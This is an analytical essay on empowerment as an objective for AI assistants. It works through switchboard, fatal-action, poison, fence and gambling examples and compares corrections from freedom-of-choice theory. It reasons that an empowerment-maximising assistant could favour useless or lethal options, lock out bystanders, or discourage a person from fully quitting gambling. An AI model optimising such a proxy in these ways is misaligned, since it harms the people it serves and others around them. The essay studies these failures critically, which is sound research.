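The gap between the board's score and the doors' score has no upper limit. Adding switches raises the board's score without changing the doors' score. Adding time raises the board's score in direct proportion but the doors' score only slowly, because extra steps only let the person walk through the same doors later. With ten steps instead of three, the board scores 30 bits and the doors score 5.36.

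Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board always has the higher empowerment score if it has more switches than there are rooms. Fewer switches can be enough. In the three-step example, two are enough because $3\log_2 3 \approx 4.75$.

These scores count whole sequences of events, so entering a room at the first step and entering it at the second count as different. Klyubin and colleagues' original definition counts only final states. Under that definition, the person can leave the board in 64 different patterns by changing none, one, two or three of the seven switches, which gives 6 bits. The doors allow five final positions, which gives 2.32 bits.

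The board still scores higher, but extra time no longer raises its score indefinitely. Seven switches have only 128 patterns, so that board's score can never exceed 7 bits. Adding switches still widens the gap without limit.

The board would get the same 9 bits even if nobody could ever have any use for the switches. Any claim that a state is worthless depends on a particular list of goals, and someone might enjoy flipping the switches or use them to signal to a helper which room they want. But picking out one of four rooms takes only 2 of the 9 bits.

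The robot's choice is artificial too. If it could both keep the board working and open the doors, empowerment would be higher than with either alone, so the measure gives no reason to block a door for its own sake. The problem arises when an assistant has to choose, as it often will when time, money or attention is limited. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also score only a single state. They note that an assistant in use would add up scores over all the states it passes through, which can change a policy's score.

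The example is less of a problem for effective empowerment, which depends on how the person behaves. When the doors are blocked, someone who only wants to enter a room keeps pushing at them. Nothing changes, so their effective empowerment is zero. If they are equally likely to want each room, their effective empowerment is 2 bits when the doors are open, so the robot makes the right choice.

But this holds only if the person ignores the switches. Someone who gives up on the doors and flips switches at random to pass the time could generate up to 9 bits, and the board would again score higher.

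### Randomly generated states

The switchboard was designed to separate the two measures. To compare them in worlds without that design, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 states at random, 50 in each of 1,000 environments. In every state, the person had eight actions to choose from and there were five possible outcomes. The researchers randomly drew the probability that each action would produce each outcome.

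Each outcome was also one of the person's possible goals, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted. For every state, the simulation computed three scores:

- capacity, which is the person's empowerment
- goal revelation, which is how much the outcome would tell an observer about the person's goal
- a score based on the person's chances of attaining each goal, which ranks these states in the same order as individual power does

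On average, the states had a capacity of 0.585 bits and a goal revelation of 0.497 bits. Both are small, since perfect control over five outcomes would give 2.32 bits. Most of these random states gave the person little control.

The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between capacity and goal revelation averaged 0.751, so the two measures ordered about seven in eight pairs of states the same way. The average between capacity and the attainment score was 0.581, or about four in five pairs.

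The same state had the highest capacity and the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. With 50 states, two unrelated scores would share a top state only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they describe it as close to a coin flip. When the top states differed, the difference in capacity was usually small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for capacity.

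The scores differ even in these neutral worlds because capacity is calculated using whichever mix of actions carries the most information. That mix can leave out an action whose results overlap with those of other actions, but a person with five possible goals has to use the best action for each, even if the results overlap. The correlation between capacity and goal revelation also fell as the worlds grew, from 0.863 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.700 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

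Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours agreement. Every outcome is something the person might want, so no switches or dust particles add to capacity, and nobody has swapped any results. They warn that adding such unwanted outcomes or swapping results can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the effects of noise than about worthless states, and it can't show how much of an ordinary house or office resembles the switchboard.

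A reader can check the switchboard scores by hand, but the simulation depends on code. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the code and carried out the derivations under one researcher's direction. They report that an independent solver gave the same capacities for the first 150 states.

### Differences that earn no credit

Some worthless differences do not raise the score. Suppose a screen next to the first section's panel of four buttons and four lamps showed one of 1,000 numbers at random. There would be 4,000 possible combinations of lamp and number, but the capacity would still be 2 bits. The screen would add almost 10 bits to the uncertainty about the state before the press, but this would cancel out because it would add the same amount to the uncertainty that remains once the onlooker knows which button the person pressed.

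*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves a more general result, which covers agents that can react to the noise as they go along. For any set of behaviours in which the agent takes account of something it cannot influence, there is another set that ignores that thing and carries at least as much information. An assistant therefore can't raise a person's empowerment by surrounding them with random events.

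Unlike empowerment, measures of novelty go up with random variety. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) reports experiments based on this difference. Children saw three machines that produced stars. One was controllable but always gave the same result, and another gave varied results that nobody could control. The third was both controllable and varied, so it was the only one that offered much empowerment.

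The same work gives the example of a dimmer dial, which is more empowering than a two-way light switch because it allows many more brightness levels. That seems right for a dial with a few useful settings, but a dial with 1,024 settings would give 10 bits, the same as ten two-way switches that separately control the heating, the cooker, the telephone and seven other things.

Most of those 1,024 settings would look the same to the person turning the dial. Levels of brightness that the person can't tell apart count as one if the channel ends at their senses, but count separately if it ends at the state of the world.

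*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that for continuous quantities such as brightness or position, the score depends on the measurement's resolution and can become infinite without noise. Without noise, each doubling of the resolution adds 1 bit to the dial's score, although nothing has changed for the person using it. The paper proposes fixing a resolution and ignoring finer differences.

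Salge and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an agent's sensors also record every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then produces a different reading. On the open grid described earlier, the agent's empowerment over five steps would rise from 5.93 bits to $\log_2 3125 \approx 11.6$ bits, even though it could not reach any new positions. Every position in every maze would get this maximum, so the score could no longer guide the agent towards one place over another.

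A designer could choose coarser sensors that miss the useless switches, but whether sensors can distinguish two states is a poor guide to whether the difference matters. Carbon monoxide, for example, has no smell or colour, so a valve that keeps it out of a bedroom adds nothing to the empowerment of a person without a detector, at least until there is enough of the gas to affect what they can do or perceive.

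## How self-destructive and harmful states are scored

Once enough gas has built up, the person passes out and can't influence anything, so only one future is open to them and their empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. An assistant that tries to keep the score high therefore has a reason to close the valve before then. But giving the person a lever that fills the room with gas would raise their empowerment, because it would let them bring about one more result, even though that result is harmful.

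### Being dead and being able to die

Under Klyubin and colleagues' definition, the lowest possible score is zero, which means the agent cannot influence anything it can perceive. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge treat this as a definition of death, since the agent can no longer recover without outside help. Their example is a robot that somebody has switched off. Even with a full battery, it cannot switch itself back on. Salge and Polani add that a designer doesn't need a separate penalty for death, because losing all control already reduces the score to zero.

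The definition fits death better than it fits some other conditions. A patient under general anaesthetic can't do anything either, so with a one-hour horizon, the start of a two-hour operation scores the same as death. The scores differ only if the horizon extends past the moment the patient wakes. Because empowerment can't fall below zero, no condition can score worse than death. A person in constant agony who can choose whether to move one finger has 1 bit of empowerment, which is more than a dead person has.

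Adding an action can't lower an agent's empowerment, however terrible the action's result, because empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing actions, including never using the new one. If the new action always leads to a state that no other action could produce, empowerment rises.

Salge and Polani describe this effect themselves, writing that an agent might prefer a place where it could jump off a cliff, even though it would never jump because the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back up. Having the option raises the agent's score, although jumping would lower it. They consider this preference sensible, and it is at least harmless for an agent that never makes mistakes.

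### A fatal fourth action

Suppose a person can take any of three safe actions at each step, and every sequence of safe actions ends in a different state. An assistant can add a fourth action, which kills the person immediately.

With a horizon of one step, the person can reach three states without the fatal action and four with it. The fatal action therefore raises their empowerment from $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits to $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, the same increase a fourth safe action would give.

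Over three steps, a fatal action adds much less empowerment than another safe action would. Three safe actions produce $3^3 = 27$ end states. The fatal action adds only one, because a person who dies at the first step and a person who dies at the third are both dead at the end. Empowerment rises from $\log_2 27 \approx 4.755$ bits to $\log_2 28 \approx 4.807$, a gain of 0.05 bits. A fourth safe action would have produced 64 end states, or 6 bits. The score still rewards the fatal action, but the reward is small because death closes off later choices.

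The reward is larger if the calculation counts whole trajectories, as in the switchboard example. The person can die in one way at the first step, in three ways at the second (once after each safe action) and in nine ways at the third. These 13 deaths join the 27 trajectories in which the person survives:

$$\log_2(27 + 1 + 3 + 9) = \log_2 40 \approx 5.32 \text{ bits}$$

The fatal action now adds 0.57 bits, about eleven times as much as before, although the person's situation has not changed. The difference grows with a longer horizon. At ten steps, the gain is about 0.00002 bits for end states but nearly $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.585$ bits for trajectories, because there are always about half as many fatal trajectories as surviving ones.

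### When an assistant would take the option away

So far the assistant has scored only the person's present state, so it would always add the fatal action. If it also counts later scores, it has to consider that the person might take that action. Let $q$ be the probability, at each step, that a living person takes the fatal action. A dead person scores zero from then on.

Take the three-step score for end states, and suppose the assistant adds the score of the present state to the score of one later state. If it leaves the fatal action available, it can expect a total of $(2-q)\log_2 28$. If it removes the action for good, the total is $2\log_2 27$. Removal gives the higher total when

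$$q > 2\left(1 - \frac{\log_2 27}{\log_2 28}\right) \approx 2.2\%$$

Now let the assistant add up scores over an endless future, with each step's score weighted 0.99 times as heavily as the one before. Writing $\gamma$ for this discount factor, the totals with and without the fatal action are:

$$\frac{\log_2 28}{1-\gamma(1-q)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\log_2 27}{1-\gamma}$$

If the person never uses the action, the total is 481 bits when it is left available and 475 when it is removed. If they use it with a probability of 0.1% at each step, the first total falls to 437 bits, well below the total for removing it. The two totals are equal when the probability is about 0.011%, or one in 9,000, per step.

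The threshold is so low because the option adds only about 1.1% to the score at any one time, while death eliminates all the person's later scores. The table gives the break-even probabilities for all three ways of scoring the example.

| How the score is calculated | Gain from the fatal action | Break-even $q$, one later state | Break-even $q$, endless future discounted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
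| One step | 0.415 bits | 41.5% | 0.26% |
| Three steps, end states | 0.052 bits | 2.2% | 0.011% |
| Three steps, whole trajectories | 0.567 bits | 21% | 0.12% |

The highest threshold is nearly 4,000 times the lowest, even though the fatal action and the person's view of it are the same in every case. Two assistants that both maximise empowerment could therefore differ in whether they give the same person the means to kill themselves or take it away, because their designers chose different horizons or discount factors.

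The model of the person's behaviour matters just as much. If the assistant assumes the person will never take the fatal action, $q$ is zero and the assistant leaves that action available in all six cases. If it assumes the person picks among the four actions at random, $q$ is 25% and it removes the action in every case but the first. Neither assumption comes from the definition of empowerment.

Salge and Polani report an example of this from a computer game. A computer-controlled companion that maximised its own empowerment kept out of the human player's line of fire, because it modelled the player as equally likely to take any available action, including shooting it. When the designers changed the model to assume that the player would not kill the companion, it was less inclined to flee, even though its objective was the same.

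A discount factor closer to 1 lowers the threshold further. At 0.999, the threshold for end states is about 0.0011% per step, and it approaches zero as the assistant becomes more patient. A patient enough assistant would remove any option that leads only to death if there were any lasting chance, however small, that the person would use it. But most dangerous things, such as a kitchen knife or a busy road, also open up many states besides death, so removing them loses more bits and the threshold is higher.

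Cote (2021) argues in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that a person's freedom depends on how capable they are of realising their options, as well as on how many they have. The maximisation in channel capacity leaves this capability out because it assumes that the person can carry out any sequence of actions perfectly, including "stay away from the edge every day for a year". A person who can't rely on themselves to do that gets the same score as one who can, and the difference shows only if the assistant has a realistic estimate of $q$.

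Heitzig and Potham expect a similar trade-off from their own measure, individual power, which is based on a person's chances of attaining possible goals. They hypothesize, "without formal analysis", that a robot concerned with someone's future power would weigh the power that person temporarily gains by having the means of self-harm against the power they would lose by using them. They expect that the robot would provide the means only if it believed the person would "most probably not actually harm themselves".

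The fatal-action example uses a different measure, but it suggests that "most probably" could greatly understate what a patient robot would require. With an endless future discounted at 0.99, a 99.9% chance of safety at each step is not enough when the three-step score counts end states, and is barely enough when it counts whole trajectories.

Instead of removing a dangerous option, an assistant may be able to ask for confirmation before carrying it out. Heitzig and Potham prove for a small model that a robot maximising their measure sometimes asks for confirmation before carrying out an order. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and a goal loses 1% of its worth with each step of delay, the robot asks once. In the fatal-action example, suppose the person has a 1% chance of choosing the action by accident. Asking them to confirm would reduce this to 0.01% if the two mistakes were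 independent and the question took no extra time. That is just below the lowest threshold in the table, so the assistant could leave the action available. Confirmation would not protect a person who chose the action deliberately.

### The fence at the top of the stairs

Online critics of empowerment have raised the same problem with more familiar examples. One pointed out that people put up fences to stop anyone falling off stairs, even though a fence also stops people jumping down them. The critic also mentioned restrictions on dangerous drugs and electrical sockets that keep live wires out of reach. These examples suggest that an assistant that maximised people's options would remove all such safeguards.

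Jacob Cannell, who has argued for building AI that empowers humanity, replied that the examples are trade-offs within empowerment. A fence that prevents death and disability can raise empowerment in the long run, because both are extremely disempowering. He said the same of a commitment not to use an addictive drug, because addiction takes away more control than the commitment does.

The break-even calculation supports this reply. A fence that reduces empowerment by 0.05 bits today is well worth building if it prevents even a small chance of losing 4.8 bits at every later step. People ordinarily see the council's fence along the road the same way.

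The critic answered that the calculation needs a model of human irrationality. An assistant that modelled people as perfectly rational would see no need for a fence, because it would not expect them to make simple, avoidable mistakes. The critic added that modelling irrationality contains most of the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. Cannell denied that any such model was necessary. He argued that the assistant understands why the fence is there even though the toddler doesn't, so it should calculate the toddler's empowerment from its own, better knowledge of the world.

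Cannell's answer works for accidents. The rate at which a toddler's foot slips is a fact about the world, and a good world model will include it as noise. Salge and Polani make this point about the cliff, saying that empowerment draws the agent slightly away from the edge if its footing is uncertain.

How far away depends again on the horizon. Suppose that, without a fence, the person has the three safe actions and the fatal jump, but each safe action ends in a fatal fall with probability $\varepsilon$. With a fence, they have three safe actions and no risk. The one-step empowerment without the fence is:

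$$\log_2\!\left(1 + 3\cdot 2^{-H(\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where $H(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the person falls. If the chance of falling is 10%, this gives 1.63 bits, which is still higher than the 1.585 bits with the fence. An assistant that compared only these scores would leave the stairs open to a toddler who fell one time in ten. It would put up the fence only if the chance exceeded about 11.6%. With the three-step score for end states, the threshold is about 0.2% per step.

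The one-step score falls here because the person's actions have become less reliable. It would fall just as far if every slip landed them safely on a mattress. Death itself lowers the score only when the assistant looks more than one step ahead.

A child may also climb over the banister on purpose, because it looks like fun. With better knowledge of the world, the assistant can learn how badly the child would be hurt, but not how likely the child is to climb. Channel capacity doesn't measure that likelihood either, because it depends on what the child could do, and the child could in principle use the stairs perfectly every time. The assistant can justify the fence only by predicting what the child will actually do.

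The critic was therefore right that the assistant needs a model of fallible behaviour, but probably overstated how good the model has to be. Records of how often young children fall down stairs would give a usable value of $q$ without a theory of why they fall. The assistant could also fit a gate that adults can open, which protects the child and barely inconveniences the adults. The problem is harder when general records are a poor guide to a particular person, as when an adult asks for something that most people use safely and a few use to kill themselves.

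### Injuries short of death

Salge and Polani argue that a robot acting to increase a person's empowerment would protect them from threats that would "destroy or maim" them, which covers injury as well as death. The claim is true of injuries that take away things the person could do. For example, if an injury removes one of the three safe actions, the person can reach $2^3 = 8$ end states over three steps instead of 27, so their empowerment drops from 4.755 bits to 3.

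But a locked door that removed the same action would also reduce empowerment by 1.755 bits. If a broken wrist and a locked door took away the same actions for the same length of time, the assistant would have no reason to prevent one rather than the other. An injury that removed no actions would not reduce empowerment at all.

The robot in Salge and Polani's account already tolerates small injuries. In another scene from the game, two enemies threaten both the companion and the player. The companion maximises a weighted combination of its own and the player's scores. It saves itself first, letting the player take some damage, and then defends the player. Salge and Polani justify this by arguing that a player might reasonably accept a minor wound to keep a companion.

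They also imagine a robot that must either scratch one human or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. A strict reading of Asimov's first law forbids the scratch. They suggest that human empowerment over a long enough period would permit it, because the surviving robots could prevent many worse injuries.

That seems right in an extreme case, but empowerment justifies it too easily. A scratch usually leaves a person able to do everything they could do before, so it doesn't reduce their empowerment. The robot would have the same reason to scratch someone even if the only benefit were a very slight increase in what that person could reach.

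Empowerment gives even more credit for delayed harm. Suppose the fatal fourth action is replaced with a poison that has no effect for ten steps and then kills. Within a three-step horizon, a person who takes it is still alive and can keep acting, so the poison counts as a fourth safe action. If every sequence still ends in a different state, the poison raises the score from 4.755 bits to 6. This increase is about 24 times the 0.05 bits added by the immediately fatal action.

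Salge and Polani point out that the mathematics allows an assistant to look further ahead. An assistant that added up scores over enough later states would eventually account for the poisoning, if its model of the world included the delayed effect.

### Harms that leave control intact

Even with a longer horizon and a perfect model of behaviour, empowerment would not account for harms that never reduce what a person can do. Suppose a person's chair causes them steady pain, but not enough to interfere with anything. Each action has the same result as before, except that the person is also in pain. In the model, this only adds "and in pain" to the name of every state. Renaming states doesn't change empowerment, so an assistant that maximises it has no reason to fix the chair.

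A device that lets a person switch pain on and off adds 1 bit to the score if it works reliably and independently of everything else they can do. The gain is the same whether the person is in pain and the device can relieve it, or they feel fine and the device can cause it.

Severe pain often lowers people's empowerment by keeping them awake or making it hard to move or concentrate. The score falls because they can do less, not because they are suffering. The original proposal did not imply that empowerment measures suffering. Salge and colleagues present pain as one of evolution's substitutes for calculating the chances of survival. A burned animal moves away because it feels pain, without working out what fire will do to its health. They offer empowerment as another guide to behaviour, which would work alongside pain. An assistant guided only by empowerment lacks whatever pain provides.

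Empowerment can also fail to penalize humiliation. Suppose an assistant reads a person's private diary aloud to their colleagues, who are embarrassed and never mention it. The person can go to the same places and do the same work as before, so their score may not change. If the colleagues shunned them, their later opportunities might shrink and their score might fall, but the assistant had already wronged them by reading the diary aloud.

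Harm to other people is easier to miss, because an assistant that maximises one person's empowerment treats everyone else as part of the surroundings. A weapon that can kill a stranger gives its owner control over one more thing, and the stranger's death lowers the owner's empowerment only if it limits what the owner can do later. The critic who raised the stair fence also objected that an assistant might teach people to build weapons. Cannell's reply about the user's own death or disability does not cover this case. Covering it would require either a prediction that the weapon will backfire on the user or a concern for the people it might kill.

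Other people can lower the score just by being active. Salge and Polani note that empowerment leads a robot to avoid people it can't predict, because they make the results of its own actions less certain. They also describe control over something shared as a limited resource, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none. They conclude that a robot should not compete with a human for control. The same reasoning applies between two humans when the assistant works for only one of them.

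Suppose the person shares the panel of four buttons and four lamps with a neighbour. Half the time, at random, the person's button works. The rest of the time, the neighbour's choice overrides it, and that choice is also random from the person's point of view. The lamp the person chooses lights 62.5% of the time and each of the others 12.5%, which gives the person 0.45 bits of empowerment. If the assistant locks the neighbour out, the person's score rises by 1.55 bits to the full 2 bits, even though the neighbour has lost all control over the panel.

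Researchers have measured such losses to bystanders in simulations. One response is to include everyone's control in the objective, as Heitzig and Potham do with a rule that gives more weight to people who have little power. They predict that their robot would be even less willing to provide the means of harming others than the means of self-harm. Such a rule would count the neighbour's loss of the panel, but not the neighbour's pain if the person used the panel to play loud music all night, as long as the neighbour could still do everything they could do before.

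## Corrections that leave preferences out

A designer can try to fix these problems without finding out what anyone wants. The formula for empowerment, $\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$, leaves open several choices that affect which states earn credit: which states count as different, which features of the world a state includes, how many steps ahead to look, and whether to take the maximum at all.

### Counting only options that differ

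In *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000), Pattanaik and Xu proposed a replacement for the counting rule to deal with similar options, such as the red car and the blue one. As van Hees explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), the new rule starts from a list of which pairs of options are similar, divides a menu into the fewest possible groups of similar options, and counts the groups. A menu with a red car and a blue car scores 1, while a menu with a red car and a train scores 2.

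The equivalent change to empowerment gives similar states a shared label, $g(S)$, and uses the label in place of the state:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;\, g(S))$$

Merging states cannot raise the score, and it removes the credit for near-duplicates. Suppose two settings of the 1,024-setting dial count as similar when they are at most 31 settings apart. The settings then form 32 groups, and the dial scores 5 bits instead of 10. On menu B, the three dead switches form one group, so the menu scores the same as menu A, as it did when the description left those switches out.

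Menu A still doesn't win, because flipping a switch has little in common with reading, and stepping into traffic has little in common with any other option on the menu.

The rule also ignores how different the options are. Van Hees notes that it gives a blue train and a red bus the same score as a blue train and a glass of red wine. An obvious improvement is to measure the distance between options. Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993) proposed ranking menus by the range they span, but van Hees objects that this gives no credit for anything in the middle. Under this rule, people who may express only the two most extreme political opinions would have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express the moderate ones. The range rule handles harm even less well, because terrible options are often extreme. It would rank a shower that runs only ice-cold or scalding above one with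 twenty comfortable settings.

Van Hees tried to build distance into Pattanaik and Xu's axioms instead. He defined the distance from an option to a menu as the distance to the nearest option on that menu. He kept the axiom that all one-option menus offer equal freedom, but changed the independence axiom. Under his version, if two menus offer equal freedom and the same option is added to both, the menu that was farther from that option now offers more. If one menu already offers more freedom, it still does after the addition as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other menu.

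These rules contradict each other even for a choice between holidays of one, two, three or four weeks. A menu with only the one-week holiday ties with a menu with only the four-week holiday. Adding the three-week holiday favours the first menu, because three weeks is further from one than from four:

$$\{1,3\} \succ \{3,4\}$$

The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest option on each of these menus, so adding it preserves the order:

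$$\{1,2,3\} \succ \{2,3,4\}$$

But adding the two-week holiday before the three-week one gives the opposite result by the same reasoning. Van Hees proves similar contradictions for the distance to the furthest option and for a weighted mixture of the nearest and furthest.

Adding up the distances to all the options avoids this contradiction but overrates near-duplicates. If a menu has a one-week and a five-week holiday, a three-week holiday is two weeks from each, a total of 4. A holiday of five weeks and one day has a total distance of about 4.3, so it would count as adding more freedom. Van Hees notes that other economists have found consistent measures of diversity by weakening the independence axiom further or by starting from a list of the options' attributes, though the second approach requires someone to decide which attributes to list.

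### Deciding which differences matter

In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Garnett discusses an example from the philosopher Lawrence Crocker. Someone who can become a baseball pitcher or a poet seems freer than someone who can become a pitcher or a shortstop (another position in baseball), because poetry is so unlike baseball. Grouping careers by first letter would put the pitcher with the poet, but nobody groups them this way because people care about what the work is like, not how its name is spelled. Garnett concludes that judgments of diversity depend on human interests and values.

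This is a problem for Carter, who wants to measure freedom without evaluating the options. In an interview with Costella (2021), *Grounding Equal Freedom*, he explained that liberals generally treat freedom as a separate standard, not defined by other valuable things such as wellbeing. His 1999 book measures freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can make, and he argued that this measure already accounts for diversity, so no separate judgment about it is needed. The first brand of washing powder in a shop lets people wash their clothes. A second brand that works equally well adds little more than the option of taking a different box off the shelf.

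Garnett reports an objection by the philosopher Matthew Kramer. Carter's formula counts combinations of actions that a person can perform together, so washing clothes is counted once with buying the first brand and again with buying the second. In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, Carter (2004) accepted that the formula was probably at fault. Empowerment has the same flaw. If each brand leaves a different empty box in the cupboard, every other state of the house has one version for each brand. Going from 7 brands to 21 triples the number of end states and adds 1.58 bits to empowerment.

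Garnett adds a problem that a better formula would not solve. One restaurant offers fifty varieties of wine and another offers fifty merlots, with the same prices, bottles and alcohol content. The first list is clearly more diverse, but the physical effects of ordering from either are almost the same. In *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, Shnayderman (2016) also argues that Carter's theory cannot account for diversity, because whether two options differ significantly seems to depend on values.

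The economist Robert Sugden asked why a measure of freedom should favour physics, when a biologist or an artist would describe changes to the world differently. Carter answered that a measure can be neutral between people's values even if the reasons for adopting it are not. He prefers the physical measure because he values autonomy and progress, but the measure does not imply that one way of life is better than another. Garnett thinks this reply may misread Sugden but is basically sound, since the reasons for valuing opportunity can also help settle how to measure it.

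Carter's answer would let a designer call a physical measure neutral, but being neutral doesn't make it a good objective for an assistant. A measure of how much matter a person can move, for example, would give a much higher score to someone with a shovel and a heap of gravel than to someone with a hearing aid.

A designer could rely instead on judgments of similarity that nearly everybody shares. Garnett's example is that people who disagree bitterly about abortion can still agree that a choice between contraception and abortion is more varied than a choice between two packets of contraceptives. Such judgments would let an assistant ignore many trivial differences without knowing what a particular person wants. They would not help with harmful options, because people also agree that being hit by a car is very different from reading. Garnett's proposal combines the number of options, their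 variety and the value of particular options, and only value could count against being hit by a car.

### Choosing what a state includes

A designer can also leave features such as the switches out of the description of the world, either by choosing features by hand or by having a program learn which ones to keep.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* analyses which features a program keeps when it is trained for empowerment. The agent carries out one of many behaviours, and a second part of the program guesses which one from the starting state and a later state. A feature is worth keeping only if it helps identify the behaviour.

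The analysis divides the features of a state into those the agent can control, those it cannot control but that affect what it can do, and all the rest. For a sailor, these might be the boat's position, the wind and the colour of a distant cloud. If the program keeps only the information it needs, and the behaviours use only what they need, the learned representation ignores the cloud. In three simulated environments with added noise, the representation was at least roughly a thousand times as sensitive to the relevant features as to the noise.

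This is useful in practice, but it doesn't correct the score. The exact formula already gives no credit for features the agent cannot influence. It still gives credit for useless switches, because the agent can control them.

The same work proves that, under three conditions, the program keeps every relevant feature, so any two states that differ in something the agent controls get different representations. The controllable part of the world must respond predictably, the score must cover a fixed number of future steps, and for any two states there must be a starting point from which the agent could reach either in that number of steps. A working switchboard can easily meet these conditions, and the program would then represent each pattern of switches differently.

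*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* presents this as an advantage over methods that learn from rewards, which can discard a feature that is irrelevant to the current reward but that the agent may need for a later task. A program that doesn't know the later tasks has to keep everything it can control. For an assistant, this means keeping the useless switches along with the cooker and the telephone.

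The program represents two later states as the same if they give the same evidence about what the agent did, even if one state is better than the other. Suppose a patient in a one-step world can be cured or killed only by taking a pill, which does one or the other with equal probability. Either result shows that the patient took the pill, so "cured" and "dead" get the same representation.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, limited the score to hand-picked features. They trained agents in much larger simulated worlds than most earlier research had used, and warned that an agent can score highly by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables". One agent was a four-legged robot in a closed arena with a ball. When the score covered all 42 variables, including the robot's joint angles, the robot learned to go to the middle of the arena, where it had the most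 room to move. It learned to go to the ball when the score covered only the ball's position.

The version with all 42 variables was also easier to exploit. One way of estimating the score responded to tiny movements, so the agent achieved high values without doing anything meaningful. Ji and colleagues therefore tracked separate measures of behaviour, such as the robot's distance from the ball. They conclude that empowerment is sensitive to how the world is represented, and that the relationship between empowerment and representation remains an open question.

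In a survival game, they based the score only on what the agent was carrying. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with full control over its health would also be able to reduce it. This removes some of the credit for self-destruction. If waiting and dying leave the same items in the agent's bag, being able to die adds nothing to the one-step score. Death still lowers later scores because a dead agent can't collect anything. The agents learned to avoid and fight enemies.

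The same choice would have a drawback for a person, because an assistant that left health out of its description would give no credit for a painkiller unless the drug enabled the person to do more. Ji and colleagues could leave health out because they already knew that control over tools was useful in the game and that the ability to starve was not. They didn't need to know what any particular player wanted, but they had to judge which kinds of control were worth having.

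### Looking further ahead

A longer horizon reduces the credit for options that lead straight to a dead end, such as the fatal action, but the delayed poison is harder to deal with. Suppose a person has three safe actions, and the poison kills at the tenth step after the dose. With a horizon of 20 steps, someone who takes it during the first ten steps is dead by the end. Someone who takes it during the last ten is still alive when the calculation stops. If every sequence of actions that a person survives leads to a different state, the scores with and without the poison are:

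$$\log_2(3^{10}\cdot 4^{10}+1) \approx 35.85 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2(3^{20}) \approx 31.70$$

The poison adds 4.15 bits, compared with 1.25 bits at a horizon of three steps. Lengthening the horizon further makes no difference, because the calculation always has ten final steps in which the poison looks safe.

The poison does count against the total if the assistant adds up the scores of later states and expects the person to take it. Ji and colleagues train an agent to maximise a sum of this kind:

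$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathfrak{E}(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathfrak{E}(s_t)$ is the empowerment of the agent's state at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent has a reason to reach and stay in states from which it can do many things.

Useless switches pass both tests. Flipping a switch closes off no options if the person can flip it back. A switch that takes no time to flip doubles the number of end states at every horizon, so it always adds 1 bit. Summing later scores even increases the switchboard's advantage in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, because a person who enters a room has to stay there with no further options and scores zero from then on, while a person at the working board can keep flipping switches.

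A score of zero seems wrong for someone who has just reached the room they wanted. Many worthwhile choices raise a milder version of this problem. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes it as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, and gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The couple will have fewer choices of holiday destination, but Myers and colleagues do not want an assistant to obstruct them. A child also creates new possibilities, so whether the couple's empowerment rises or falls overall would depend on the horizon and the description of the world, but not on their wish for a child.

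With a long enough horizon, temporary restrictions also stop affecting the score. On a walled grid of 11 by 11 cells, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 61 cells in five steps from the centre (5.93 bits) but only 21 from a corner (4.39 bits). With a horizon of 20 steps, it can reach all 121 cells from either place, and both score 6.92 bits. In a world where people can eventually get everywhere, an assistant with a long enough horizon would have no reason to let somebody out of a corner sooner.

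### Scoring what the person actually does

Effective empowerment removes the maximum from the formula. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines it as:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t^H;\, s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

The person's policy $\pi_H$ gives the probability that they take each action in each state, and $\pi_R$ is the assistant's policy. The person's action at time $t$ is $a_t^H$. The later state $s^+$ comes from a random number of steps ahead, with nearer times more likely. Each term measures how much knowing $a_t^H$ helps to predict $s^+$, given the current state and the way the person and the assistant actually behave.

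Myers and colleagues claim that this objective helps people reach "the desired states, not all states". They also use it for a practical reason: an assistant can observe what a person does, but not every other way the person might have behaved. Because people usually act on what they want, their preferences influence the score even though the formula doesn't include them.

The claim holds for options a person never uses. Someone who chooses reading and walking equally often gets 1 bit from that choice when looking one step ahead. Three dead switches and a clear path into traffic add nothing if the person ignores them. None of the other corrections removes the credit for both useless and terrible options.

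But people also do things they would rather not do. Suppose a man chooses every evening between going to the betting shop and staying at home, and wishes he could stop gambling. The table gives the one-step score for that choice.

| Evenings at the betting shop | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 0% | 0 bits |

An assistant that maximised this score would have a reason to help him cut down from nine evenings in ten to five in ten, and then to discourage him from cutting down further. It would treat the choir the same way as the betting shop. If gambling used up his money and left him with less to do, his later scores would fall, and the assistant might help him stop. If he could afford the losses, his wish to stop would not count until he acted on it.

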